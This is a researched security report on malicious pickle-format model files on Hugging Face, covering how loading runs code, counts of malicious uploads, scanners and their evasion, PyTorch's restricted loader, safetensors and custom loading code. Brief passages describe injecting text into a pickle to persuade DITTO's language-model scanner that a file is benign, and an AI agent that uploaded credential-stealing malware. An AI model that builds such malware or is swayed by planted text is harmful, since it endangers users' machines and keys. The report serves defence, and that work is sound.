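Loading a downloaded model can run code, just as installing a package can. This is usually because the model is saved in pickle, a format PyTorch users have long used. Researchers have reported hundreds of malicious pickle models on Hugging Face, but many were other researchers' tests, and clear evidence that any of them harmed anyone is hard to find.

### How loading a file can call a function

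In memory, a trained model is a collection of Python objects: arrays of numbers, the names of the layers they belong to, settings, and the links between them. To save the model to a file, a program has to convert these objects into a sequence of bytes with enough information for another program to rebuild them.

Pickle can save numbers and text by writing out their values, but Python programmers can also define their own kinds of object, and rebuilding one may require running a particular function. Pickle therefore stores instructions as well as data. The file contains the name of a function and the values to pass to it, and the loader imports that function and calls it. Whoever creates the object chooses the function, through the `__reduce__` method, and pickle does not check that the function has anything to do with rebuilding the object.

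The loader works as a small stack machine. It reads the instructions in order and keeps its working values on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items at the top. A harmless pickle that prints a line needs only five instructions:

| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Import a function | Finds Python's `print` function | `print` |
| Add text | Puts the word "Hello" on the stack | `print`, "Hello" |
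| Bundle | Wraps the text as a list of arguments | `print`, ("Hello") |
| Call | Takes both items off, runs `print` and stores the result | `None` |
| Stop | Returns the top item to the user's program | Empty |

The fourth instruction prints "Hello" before the loader has returned anything. The fifth returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The file contains no model. An attacker who wants the download to seem normal can put a call like this before the instructions that rebuild a real model.

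ReversingLabs researchers made a harmless pickle that writes a text file when loaded. They then damaged it by inserting one stray byte just before the stop instruction. Loading the damaged pickle ended in an error, but the text file was already on the disk. So a user whose download fails to load can't assume that nothing ran.

Many people load pickles without knowing it. A PyTorch weight file, which usually ends in `.pt`, `.pth` or `.bin`, is normally a ZIP archive containing a pickle called `data.pkl`. PyTorch's `torch.load` function opens the archive and loads the pickle. Newer versions of PyTorch by default limit which functions a file can call, and the safetensors format stores no function calls, but pickle is still widely used. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) found that pickle-based formats made up about 55% of the models it counted on Hugging Face in July 2024. *PickleBall*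 (2025) followed repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month for about two years and found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising.

Ordinary PyTorch files also contain function calls, which PyTorch uses to rebuild its tensors. Published counts of malicious models therefore depend heavily on how people decide which calls are attacks.

### JFrog's hundred models

In early 2024, the software company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* says the count includes only models with "real, harmful payloads", not false positives. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% of them were PyTorch models and the rest used TensorFlow Keras.

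But the same JFrog post says that most "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face come from researchers or people hoping to earn a reward for reporting a flaw. One such model opened the calculator on a Mac, a traditional way to show that code has run. JFrog's own team uploaded another to show that it could get past Hugging Face's scan.

JFrog does not say how many of the 100 models were tests, and its post supports two readings. Fewer than half were attacks if its remark about researchers applies to these models, but most may have been attacks if JFrog had already removed the tests from its count.

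JFrog was most worried by `goober2`, a model uploaded by a new user called baller423. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's. The code had separate versions for Windows and for other systems. It connected to an address on KREONET, a South Korean research network, which JFrog took as a possible sign that researchers were involved.

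After that model disappeared, JFrog found the same code with different addresses in models from a user called star23. One carried a warning not to download it. Zhao and colleagues later examined ten star23 models, labeled "for research use", whose code connected to addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. They suspected that the uploader was hiding his or her real location by using other people's machines.

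Despite the warning label, loading one of these models would have opened a working reverse shell and offered a stranger control of the user's computer. JFrog argues that researchers should not publish code that connects to a live address. Still, a thief has little reason to warn people away, so the models were more likely uploaded for research or as a prank than for theft.

### The first systematic count

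JFrog had not explained in detail how it separated harmful models from harmless ones. *Models Are Codes*, the first systematic study of the problem, describes its method step by step.

Zhao and colleagues worked with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that keeps its own copy of Hugging Face. Over more than three months, they examined 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, about 179 terabytes in all. They included datasets because 6,578 of them had a loading script, which at that time ran by default when someone loaded the dataset.

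Their program, MalHug, treated a PyTorch model like this:

1. It took the pickle out of the archive and translated it into readable instructions, without running any of them.
2. It looked for instructions that import or call something, and for functions on a list of risky ones, such as those that run system commands or open network connections.
3. It turned the suspicious parts back into ordinary code and traced how data moved through them. Code that collects details of the computer and then sends them to an outside server is more suspicious than code that does only one of these things.
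4. It searched for known patterns that the tracing could miss, such as disguised commands.

Experienced researchers then reviewed the results by hand. For Keras models, MalHug looked for Lambda layers, which can contain Python code.

Of the 4,639 hits in the search for risky functions and features, 91% were calls to `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name. Hugging Face labeled it unsafe because a file could use it to reach a dangerous function. Zhao and colleagues checked what the calls fetched and found no malicious use. A scanner that treated every `getattr` call as an attack would have raised thousands of false alarms.

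The final count was 91 malicious models, or roughly one in every 7,800, and 9 malicious dataset scripts. Of the models, 76 used pickle or a closely related format and 15 used Lambda layers. One of the dataset scripts stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser.

The manual review identified some of these 91 as researchers' experiments that posed no direct harm, but the paper lists such experiments as a category of malicious behavior, alongside remote control and information theft. The paper illustrates its method by analyzing `MustEr/gpt2-elite`, a model from the account that JFrog's researchers had used for a test upload.

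Zhao and colleagues also found that the first half of 2024 had the highest share of malicious uploads, and they suggest that attacks were increasing. The evidence for this is weak because Hugging Face had probably removed many older malicious models before the study began, and people were uploading more models of every kind.

Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites JFrog's higher figure of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million. This is also a count of code, so it doesn't show that there were 400 attempts to hurt somebody.

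### nullifAI and the VShell files

ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scan had not flagged, and reported them on January 20, 2025. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours. ReversingLabs called the technique nullifAI. *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalog of supply chain attacks, dates the discovery to February.

Both files contained a reverse shell, but their creator had compressed them in the 7z format instead of ZIP. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why the scan missed them. The 7z format also meant that `torch.load`, the usual way to load a model, would have failed before any malicious code ran. A victim would have had to unpack the file and then load the pickle separately. The pickles were also damaged just after the malicious code.

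ReversingLabs concluded that the models looked like a test of a new method. One was called `ballr7`, similar to the names JFrog had found a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* notes this resemblance and other signs that researchers were responsible, but it also repeats JFrog's point that researchers' tests usually avoid doing harm, whereas these models opened a working route into the user's machine.

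*From .pth to p0wned*, a post by the security company Rapid7 (last updated in July 2026), describes files that are harder to explain as research. Rapid7 found four weight files with names like `ws.pth` and `kcp.pth` in one Hugging Face account. When a program loaded the files, they ran commands that downloaded further code. The last program in the chain was made with VShell, a tool for controlling computers remotely. VShell's makers designed it for security testing, but criminals and suspected state-backed groups use it too. The attacker hid the controlling server behind a Cloudflare service.

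This was a complete attack kit, with a second stage ready to download and a server listening for connections. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files when Rapid7 examined them. Rapid7 does not name any victims.

It is unclear who would have loaded them. Two of the files were only 495 bytes long, and their names didn't imitate any known model. Nobody looking for a language model would find `kcp.pth`. The attacker may have planned to send particular people a link, or to make a company's server load the file. One of the weight files also fetched its second program from the same Hugging Face account, so the attacker was using the site as free storage on a domain that many companies trust.

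### The 2026 finds

Hala Ali and Andrew Case (2026) instead check models by running them. Their paper, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describes ModelShield, which loads each model in isolation, gives it made-up input and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. It reports a model only if these requests add up to something harmful.

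The researchers tested 145,000 models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026, of which 105,000 were on Hugging Face and the rest on two other hubs, ModelScope and Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and describe two of them as real-world malware. They kept scanning Hugging Face until August 19, covering 224,164 models, and found 105 more malicious ones, of which they again singled out two.

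| Model | What it posed as | What it did | When researchers found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lqc_model` | A Qwen2 language model | Opened a reverse shell | After three days and 108 downloads |
| `test-lora-weights` | A small add-on that adapts a model | Collected details of the computer and its environment variables, and sent data out | May 5, 2026 |
| `minilm-finetuned` | A version of MiniLM, a small language model | Started command shells | Within an hour, after 126 downloads |
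| `aaaadsdf` | A Llama language model | Searched the command history for credentials and opened a reverse shell | After three hours |

The first was a crude fake. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), its settings file described a model that needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but the weight file was only 10 kilobytes. Hugging Face's scanners had either found no issue or not yet finished. The uploader had packed the pickle in a TAR archive, an older format that *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) had already described as a way around scanners. The repository's history shows repeated uploads on two consecutive days, as if the uploader was still trying to get the file to work.

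Hugging Face had flagged the files in `test-lora-weights` as unsafe but still let people download them when *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) reported the repository. Its name suggests a test, but Ali classed it as malicious because of what it did when loaded. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to load a file, but a file's behavior is weaker evidence of what the uploader wanted. Similarly, `lqc_model` came from an account with "Testing" in its name, and nobody has identified the people behind any of the four.

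When Ali and Case loaded 84 files that an earlier research team had collected as examples of malicious models, a third did no damage. One contained no malicious code, four failed before doing anything, and 23 ran harmlessly. Of those 23, 16 only printed some text, like the example above, and others left behind files with names such as `YOUAREHACKED.txt`.

Their own 146 finds had at least done something that matched an attack pattern, but the patterns are broad. They added one after finding a model that ran `touch`, a command that can create an empty file. Only four of the 146 (under 3%) had behavior they called real-world malware.

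On Hugging Face, the spring scan found about one malicious model in every 2,600, three times the rate in *Models Are Codes*. This doesn't show that the problem has tripled, because Ali and Case used a different method and looked only at new uploads, many of which Hugging Face might have removed before a later count.

They also found that malicious code sometimes runs only after loading, when a program uses the model. This happened in 19 of the 41 models from the spring, for instance because the pickle returned a function that did the harm when called. In the other 22, the code ran during loading. A user who loads a model in a secure test environment and sees nothing suspicious may still have a malicious file.

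### What is known about victims

A malicious upload harms nobody until someone loads it, and there is much less evidence of people loading malicious models than of people uploading them. *The Art of Hide and Seek* nonetheless treats the number of malicious repositories as evidence of the threat's "real-world severity".

JFrog comes closest to identifying victims of a pickle model. Users had reported that one of star23's models contained a dangerous payload, and JFrog inferred that these users were victims. They may have been, but they could also have noticed a warning or inspected the file before loading it. JFrog describes no reports of anyone losing data or control of a machine.

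JFrog also tried to find out what the attacker would do with a victim's computer. It set up a honeypot, a decoy computer containing fake secrets, and connected it to the attacker's server. The server accepted the connection but sent no commands, and the connection ended after a day. The attacker may have recognized the honeypot, or may not have been monitoring the server.

Download counts are no better evidence here than they were for PyPI packages. JFrog scans every new model on Hugging Face several times a day, Ant Group copied most of the site, and Ali and Case had to download each model they tested. When an unknown model from an unknown account gets 126 downloads in its first hour, most of them probably come from automated systems. Some of those systems only read the file, and others load it on a machine with nothing worth stealing.

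Reports often ignore this. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The title turns the downloads into victims. (Those models used GGUF, a different format, and the main campaign hid its malware at the end of the file.)

The best evidence that malicious models have reached real users also comes from a case that did not involve pickle. In autumn 2026 the security company Pluto Security found 31 repositories on Hugging Face, many posing as small Qwen2 models, that installed cryptocurrency miners. Python scripts supplied with the models installed the miners if the user had agreed to trust the author's code. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*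 that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Pluto's researchers also saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, but Pluto Security warned that this was not the number of infected servers. The count of nine machines is not the total either, since it covers only one group that the researchers happened to observe. Mining leaves a public record of payments, unlike password theft or reverse shells, so investigators could at least tell that the attack had worked on somebody.

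ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes another campaign that relied on scripts, which JFrog reported on November 24. An AI agent uploaded a fake Llama model that stole credentials. Fourteen seconds later, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password. JFrog found no sign that the malware had sent back data from anyone else.

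Confirmed victims of malicious pickle models are scarce for two plausible reasons. The first is that victims don't find out. A reverse shell can open in the background while the model loads, without crashing anything, and a company that later discovers a stolen key may be unable to trace the theft to a model one of its developers tried months before.

Few people load these malicious pickle models. Each one described here came from an account with no known following, and the uploader had to wait for somebody to choose it out of millions of models. The LiteLLM attackers, by contrast, targeted a package that already had users.

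Both explanations are probably partly right, but the second suggests the larger danger. An attacker who took over the account behind a popular pickle model could replace the file and reach its existing users at once. Zhao and colleagues list leaked Hugging Face tokens and abandoned account names as possible ways to do this. Unit 42's experiment showed that using abandoned names works.

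## Scanners, restricted loaders and safetensors

Developers using a stranger's model can guard against malicious pickles in three ways. They can scan the file before loading it, use a restricted loader that blocks most function calls, or choose a file format that can't contain function calls. Scanners require the least effort from users but are the easiest to evade. The main safe format, safetensors, keeps the weight file from running code, but other files in the same folder may do so, and many models still come as pickles.

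### Forbidden and permitted functions

Most scanners read a pickle's instructions without running them, note which functions the file would import, and compare the names with a list.

ModelScan, a free scanner from the security company Protect AI, relies mainly on a list of forbidden functions, such as those that run system commands. But Python and its add-on packages contain a huge number of functions, and some call a forbidden one internally. If a pickle names one of these functions instead, the forbidden name doesn't appear in the file, so the scanner doesn't flag it.

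Fickling, from Trail of Bits, takes the opposite approach and flags everything outside a list of permitted functions. It misses far less, but every machine learning library uses its own functions to rebuild its models, and these change between releases. Fickling's default list contains only a few of Python's built-in functions, so it flags almost every real model.

Longer lists would not fully solve this, because the same function can be harmless in one model and harmful in another. One such function is `getattr`, which Ultralytics' YOLO models call as a normal part of loading.

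PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, combines the two lists. When a function is on neither, Hugging Face shows its name and leaves the decision to the user. *The Art of Hide and Seek* argues that most users can't judge whether the function is safe and will ignore the warnings after seeing enough harmless ones. Harmless warnings are common. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected Hugging Face's verdicts on 8,859 pickle files from popular recent repositories. Hugging Face had labelled 2,998 of them (34%) "caution" and another 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected those 21 by hand and found nothing malicious.

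### Tests with files built to evade scanners

The researchers behind *The Art of Hide and Seek* made their own malicious files and ran them through four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan, and the online scans of Hugging Face and Protect AI. They exploited three kinds of weakness:

- **Packaging.** Machine learning libraries accept pickles inside many kinds of archive and compressed file. The researchers found 22 routes by which five libraries end up loading a pickle, and 19 of them got past every scanner. The nullifAI models probably escaped notice for a similar reason.
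- **Errors.** Some unusual files make a scanner stop with an error, although the library can still load them. Seven of the nine errors the researchers found got past all four scanners.
- **Unlisted functions.** With the help of a language model, the researchers searched Python's built-in libraries and three popular packages, and found 133 functions that an attacker could use. Protect AI's online scanner missed 89% of them, and the other three missed nearly all.

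The 89% figure comes from researchers who were looking for gaps, so it does not measure how much malware scanners miss. Many real uploads call functions that are on every forbidden list. ModelScan recognized 75 of the 84 malicious files that *PickleBall* collected, mostly from Hugging Face. Protect AI updated its scanner after hearing about some of the gaps.

Python's own pickle tools can create gaps in scanning. Python includes two programs for loading pickles and a third for inspecting them, with no official specification that all three must follow. PickleScan and ModelScan depend on the inspection program, so if it reads a file differently from the loaders, they can approve something other than what the user will run. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) generated random valid pickles, ran each one through all three programs and compared the results. It found 14 differences, four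 of which could get malicious files past scanners like Hugging Face's. Six fixes were out by the time the paper was published in May.

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) added attack code to 3,000 models and tested five tools on these and 3,000 ordinary models. ModelTracer loads a model and monitors what it does, and `weights_only` is PyTorch's restricted loader.

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models caught (of 3,000) | Ordinary models flagged (of 3,000) |
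|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Both lists | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Permitted list | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| ModelTracer | Behavior during loading | 2,681 | 0 |
| `weights_only` | Permitted list during loading | 2,039 | 54 |

PickleScan flagged none of the ordinary models, but Hugging Face's own scanners had already passed them, so it was unlikely to flag any. It also detected none of the malicious models, though Hugging Face's version of PickleScan did mark examples of two of the three attack types as suspicious because they used unfamiliar functions. The test of the free version probably did not count such warnings as detections.

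In 2,000 of the malicious models, the pickle called a function from a little-known package or from a code file supplied with the model. In the other 1,000, it called a function that allowlists permit, but the victim had already installed a package that replaced this function with a harmful one. All 961 models that `weights_only` let through were in this second group. This is more a problem with packages than with restricted loading, because a tampered package can run code by itself, and an attacker who can get somebody to install one hardly needs a malicious model as well.

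ModelTracer did well here because most of the attack code started programs or opened network connections, the main things it checks for. In the *PickleBall* tests it missed 40 of the 84 malicious files, partly because it doesn't check for file reads or writes. Some of those 40 may have done nothing worth reporting, since this appears to be the collection in which Ali and Case found many harmless files.

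### Judging how a file uses a function

Qin and colleagues built their scanner, DITTO, to consider what a pickle does with a function as well as which function it names.

1. DITTO has the machine learning library open the file in the usual way, so the library's own code finds the pickle whatever the packaging. It intercepts the pickle before the library loads it.
2. It works through the instructions on an imitation of pickle's stack. When an instruction would import, call or change something outside a permitted list, DITTO records what would have happened and does not do it.
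3. It discards the routine steps, which shortens the record by almost 90% on average.
4. A language model reads the rest and decides whether it describes normal rebuilding or an attack.

The researchers compared DITTO with three older scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious models.

| Scanner | Models it could read (of 1,051) | Benign models flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
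| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

The percentages cover only the files that each scanner could read. Seven malicious files had unusual packaging that none of the older scanners could read, and the table does not count these files as misses. Counting them would raise PickleScan's miss rate from 0% to at least 8%, and ModelScan's from 8.4% to at least 15%.

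Even a false alarm rate of 0.7% is high when malicious models are so rare. At Ali and Case's spring 2026 rate of one in 2,600, DITTO would raise about 18 false alarms for each malicious model, ModelScan about 130 and PickleScan about 750. The real numbers may be lower, because Qin and colleagues' benign models include hundreds that Hugging Face had failed to scan, as well as the 21 it had wrongly labelled unsafe.

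DITTO's perfect detection score mainly shows that it recognizes known attacks. Of the 92 malicious models, 83 came from the *PickleBall* collection, and two were the researchers' own inventions. The score also depends on the language model, which was DeepSeek V4 Flash. When the researchers substituted GPT-4.1 nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious models, all of them harmless demonstrations of an attack, such as a command that prints a message. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes.

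An attacker might also write text into the pickle to persuade the language model that everything is normal. Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test and DITTO still reported the attack, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt could succeed. DITTO takes about four seconds per model and the other scanners take a quarter of a second or less, a difference that matters to a site with millions of models.

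### PyTorch's restricted loader

A restricted loader checks each import in a pickle file against a list of permitted imports as it loads the file, and stops with an error if an import isn't on the list. A gap in the list can therefore stop a good model from loading, but it doesn't let an attack through.

PyTorch introduced the `weights_only` setting in version 1.13, in 2022, and made it the default in version 2.6, in January 2025. The setting limits `torch.load` to the functions needed to rebuild tensors and little else. Before version 2.6, `torch.load` ran any function specified in a file unless the user had turned the setting on.

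Many harmless models need functions that the list doesn't allow. *PickleBall* was able to analyze 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model called a function that `weights_only` blocks. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

A user who gets the error can either approve additional functions, which requires knowing whether they are safe, or set `weights_only=False` and give up the protection. Some libraries turn the setting off in their own code. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so because its models would not load otherwise, so its users can lose the protection without changing the setting themselves. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) also attributes low adoption of `weights_only` to compatibility concerns.

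NVIDIA's NeMo, a toolkit for building speech and language models, turns it off too. *The Art of Hide and Seek* reported that NeMo loaded PyTorch files unsafely. NVIDIA agreed that the problem was real but said it could not fix it "without rendering the application unusable". It listed the issue as a known risk to review after a year.

The loader can also have bugs. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a malicious file run code even with `weights_only` turned on. PyTorch's documentation had presented that setting as safe, according to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, so people who had updated before OSV published its entry in April 2025 were safe. The flaw mostly affected careful users of older versions who had turned the setting on themselves.

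PyTorch fixed another flaw, CVE-2026-24747, in version 2.10.0. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) explains that the loader did not properly check whether an instruction suited the object it was changing, or whether a file held as much data as it declared. A malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. Fixes like this reach some users slowly. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, which are packaged in two releases of the Debian operating system, as vulnerable.

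Despite these flaws, `weights_only` protects much better than a scanner. It blocked all 84 malicious files in the *PickleBall* collection, and both flaws have fixes.

### Rules drawn from a library's source code

PyTorch uses the same permitted list for every model. PickleBall, a research tool, makes a separate list for each kind of model, on the principle that a model can be rebuilt without running any attack code. For example, a loader with a list made for flair models can refuse anything those models don't need.

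PickleBall gets this information from the source code of the library that will load the model, because an attacker may have written the model file and model makers rarely publish the program that saved it. The user names the library and the class of object the file should contain.

1. PickleBall puts the class at the head of a queue and takes classes from the queue one at a time.
2. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, which tells pickle how to rebuild it, PickleBall reads which function the method returns. It permits the pickle to import and call that function, and adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue.
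3. If there is no such method, PickleBall permits the pickle to import the class. It then adds the class's more specialized versions and the types of the values it holds to the queue.
4. When the queue is empty, the policy is finished.

This takes a median of 14 seconds and happens only when the library changes. A modified version of pickle then enforces the policy on every file, using separate lists of what the file may import and what it may call. The policies in the tests permitted between 767 and 1,816 imports, but at most 64 calls.

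Python programs can add values to an object at any time, so the source code does not always show everything a model contains. PickleBall therefore keeps loading when it meets an import outside the policy. It puts an empty placeholder in the model and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. A flair model with leftover training records can load this way because normal use never touches those records.

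PickleBall was tested on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious ones. A benign model counted as loaded only if it gave the same output as with ordinary pickle. PickleBall and `weights_only` both blocked every malicious model. PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign ones (79.8%), and `weights_only` loaded 157 (62.3%).

| Library | Benign models | Loaded with `weights_only` | Loaded with PickleBall |
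|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 and YOLOv11 (images) | 63 | 0 | 19 |
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |

PickleBall's whole advantage over `weights_only` comes from four libraries whose models `weights_only` cannot load at all. PickleBall works well for flair but poorly for YOLO, which accounts for 44 of its 51 failures. Many YOLO files refer to components by names that differ from those in the source code, so PickleBall's policy does not recognize them.

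PickleBall is not yet convenient to use. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the libraries before their analysis would work, and Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their comparison because it has to be set up for each library. Its perfect blocking score also comes from tests with attacks that were not designed to target PickleBall. An attacker might be able to do harm by combining permitted functions, though the researchers knew of no such attack. PickleBall also relies on the library being safe, so it would offer no protection if the library itself contained malicious code, as Ultralytics did in December 2024.

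### How safetensors stores a model

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a format for weights that could not run code. A file has three parts, as *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes:

| Part | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Header length | 8 bytes | The size of the header |
| Header | Up to 100 megabytes | A list of the tensors, written as text in the JSON format |
| Data | The rest of the file | The numbers in each tensor, one tensor after another |

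For each tensor, the header gives a name, the type of number, the shape, and the positions in the data where the tensor starts and ends. Suppose a tensor called `bias` has two rows of three 16-bit numbers. Six numbers at two bytes each take up 12 bytes, so if `bias` comes first in the data, the header gives its positions as 0 and 12. The loader copies those 12 bytes into memory and treats them as six numbers.

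Unlike a pickle, a safetensors file contains no instructions, and the loader never looks up a function by name. If an attacker replaced `bias` in the header with a system command, the loader would only read the command as a tensor's name.

A safetensors file can't rebuild a model by itself. The code for the model's layers has to come from elsewhere, usually a library the user has already installed, and a separate settings file records which layers to build.

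Safetensors also has advantages unrelated to security. A program can read one tensor without loading the rest of the file, and can use the data directly from disk without making extra copies. This saves time with large models, especially when a developer splits one across several processors.

### What safetensors leaves exposed

A safetensors loader could have a bug. CVE-2026-24747 arose partly because PyTorch's loader trusted a size that the file declared, and a safetensors loader likewise has to check every position in the header instead of trusting it. It has much less to check than a pickle loader, and PyTorch notes that it is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors. An outside review also found the format safe, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

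Other files in the same repository are a bigger worry. Publishers often keep the old pickle when they add a safetensors version, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. People who adapt a model can also add a new pickle. *PickleBall* found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included a pickle of the training settings, even though the original developers had released all three models in safetensors. A repository may also include Python code that runs when a user loads the model. The safetensors label on a repository therefore covers only its weight files.

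Converting an old model to safetensors can run an attacker's code on the machine that does the conversion, because the conversion program normally has to load the pickle to read the weights. The danger is greater with an online service that converts models for many people. An attacker who took control of it might steal its tokens or tamper with other people's models, and users would receive the altered weights as safetensors files from a source they trusted. A service can reduce this risk by using a restricted loader and converting each model in a separate, temporary environment that holds no tokens.

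### How many models still use pickle

Researchers often cite a figure from *PickleBall*, that people download repositories with pickle models 2.1 billion times a month. Applegate and Kellas repeat it and add that the number was 500 million two years earlier. The figure is for March 2025 and counts every download from a popular repository that contained at least one pickle, whichever file the user took:

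- Repositories with both pickle and safetensors models had 1.7 billion downloads.
- Repositories that offered models only as pickles had a little over 400 million.

So in about 80% of cases, the user could have downloaded a safetensors file and may well have done so. The growth is also hard to interpret, because a repository that adds safetensors but keeps its old pickle stays in the total, and because the number of repositories in the study rose from 2,296 to 16,661 as Hugging Face grew. But 400 million downloads from pickle-only repositories is still a lot, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories were pickle-only.

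More recent figures suggest that developers of new models have largely stopped using pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and 929 of them (9.3%) contained a pickle model. In March 2025, *PickleBall* had found pickles in 44.9% of popular repositories, but it included repositories of every age, so the fall to 9.3% exaggerates how fast the whole site has changed. Older models remain online and in use. Even among the new repositories, one pickle model from OpenAI had 7.2 million downloads a month.

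The share of all models that use safetensors is unclear, because the published counts disagree:

- Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls it the default format on the site and says "tens of thousands of models" use it.
- *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) gives more than 700,000, which would have been nearly 40% of the 1.8 million models on Hugging Face in July 2025.
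- *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) puts it at 6.6% of models released with weights.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the least downloaded 80% and found that the popular models were slightly more likely to use safetensors. Studies of popular repositories, like Qin and colleagues', may therefore make the site as a whole look safer than it is.

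### Why pickle persists

Pickle can save almost any Python object, which suits libraries whose models contain more than tensors. A YOLO file, for example, can hold the assembled model and its training records, and users can load it in one step. To switch to safetensors, the library's developers would have to store the extra information elsewhere and write code to rebuild the model. Millions of existing files would still be pickles, so the library would have to keep loading them or stop supporting the users who rely on them.

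PyTorch also still saves models as pickles by default. Most people who train a model use PyTorch, and unless their library saves safetensors for them, they produce a pickle without choosing to. This may change, as Hugging Face handed safetensors over to the PyTorch Foundation in spring 2026 and is working with PyTorch's developers on letting PyTorch itself save models in the format.

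## Code and templates shipped beside the weights

A developer who downloads weights only in the safetensors format can still run a stranger's code, because a model's repository usually holds other files. Some models come with Python files, which the loader runs if the user allows it. Most chat models come with a template, a short program that formats the conversation each time somebody sends a message.

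### A setting that lets a model bring its own code

Many developers load models with Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face. It contains code for the common model designs, so it can read a model's settings file, build the right layers and fill them with the downloaded weights. When researchers publish a model with a new design, such as a new way of representing word order, the library may lack the code for it. They put that Python code in the model's repository so that users don't each have to write it again.

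Transformers runs this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, give the language model DeepSeek-R1 as an example. Its repository includes a Python file called `configuration_deepseek.py`. Loading a model like this takes four steps:

1. The developer gives the library the model's name and turns the setting on.
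2. The library downloads the settings file, which lists the Python files the model needs.
3. It downloads those files, saves copies and imports them, which runs their code.
4. It builds the model and loads the weights.

An attacker's code would run in the third step, before the library loads any weights, so it would run whatever the weight format. The code has the same access to the machine as any other program the developer runs, so it can open a reverse shell or copy keys.

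The setting doesn't check the code. A user who turns it on is trusting everyone who can change the repository, including an attacker who takes over the maker's account. Because the library saves copies, a malicious file downloaded once may run again the next time the user loads the model, even offline.

### How many models have custom code

Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories with custom loading code on three general model hubs (Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG) and two small collections (OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub).

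| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All model repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

That makes about 46,000 repositories, or just under 2% of the total. On Hugging Face, people created a few dozen a month in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025. The researchers link that peak to the release of Llama 4 and Qwen 3 the same month, because users quickly publish adapted versions of major new models.

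The number of models that actually need custom code is probably lower. On the three large hubs, the researchers counted any repository that had a "custom code" tag or contained a file with a typical name, such as `tokenizer.py`. Some repositories may keep these files after Transformers has added built-in support for the model's design. Some are also likely to be copies. OpenCSG gained 3,863 of its 6,165 repositories in August 2024, which the researchers attribute to a new feature for mirroring other sites.

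However, the share of repositories can differ from the share of use. DeepSeek-R1 is one of the 36,697 on Hugging Face, and it has far more users than most of the two million others.

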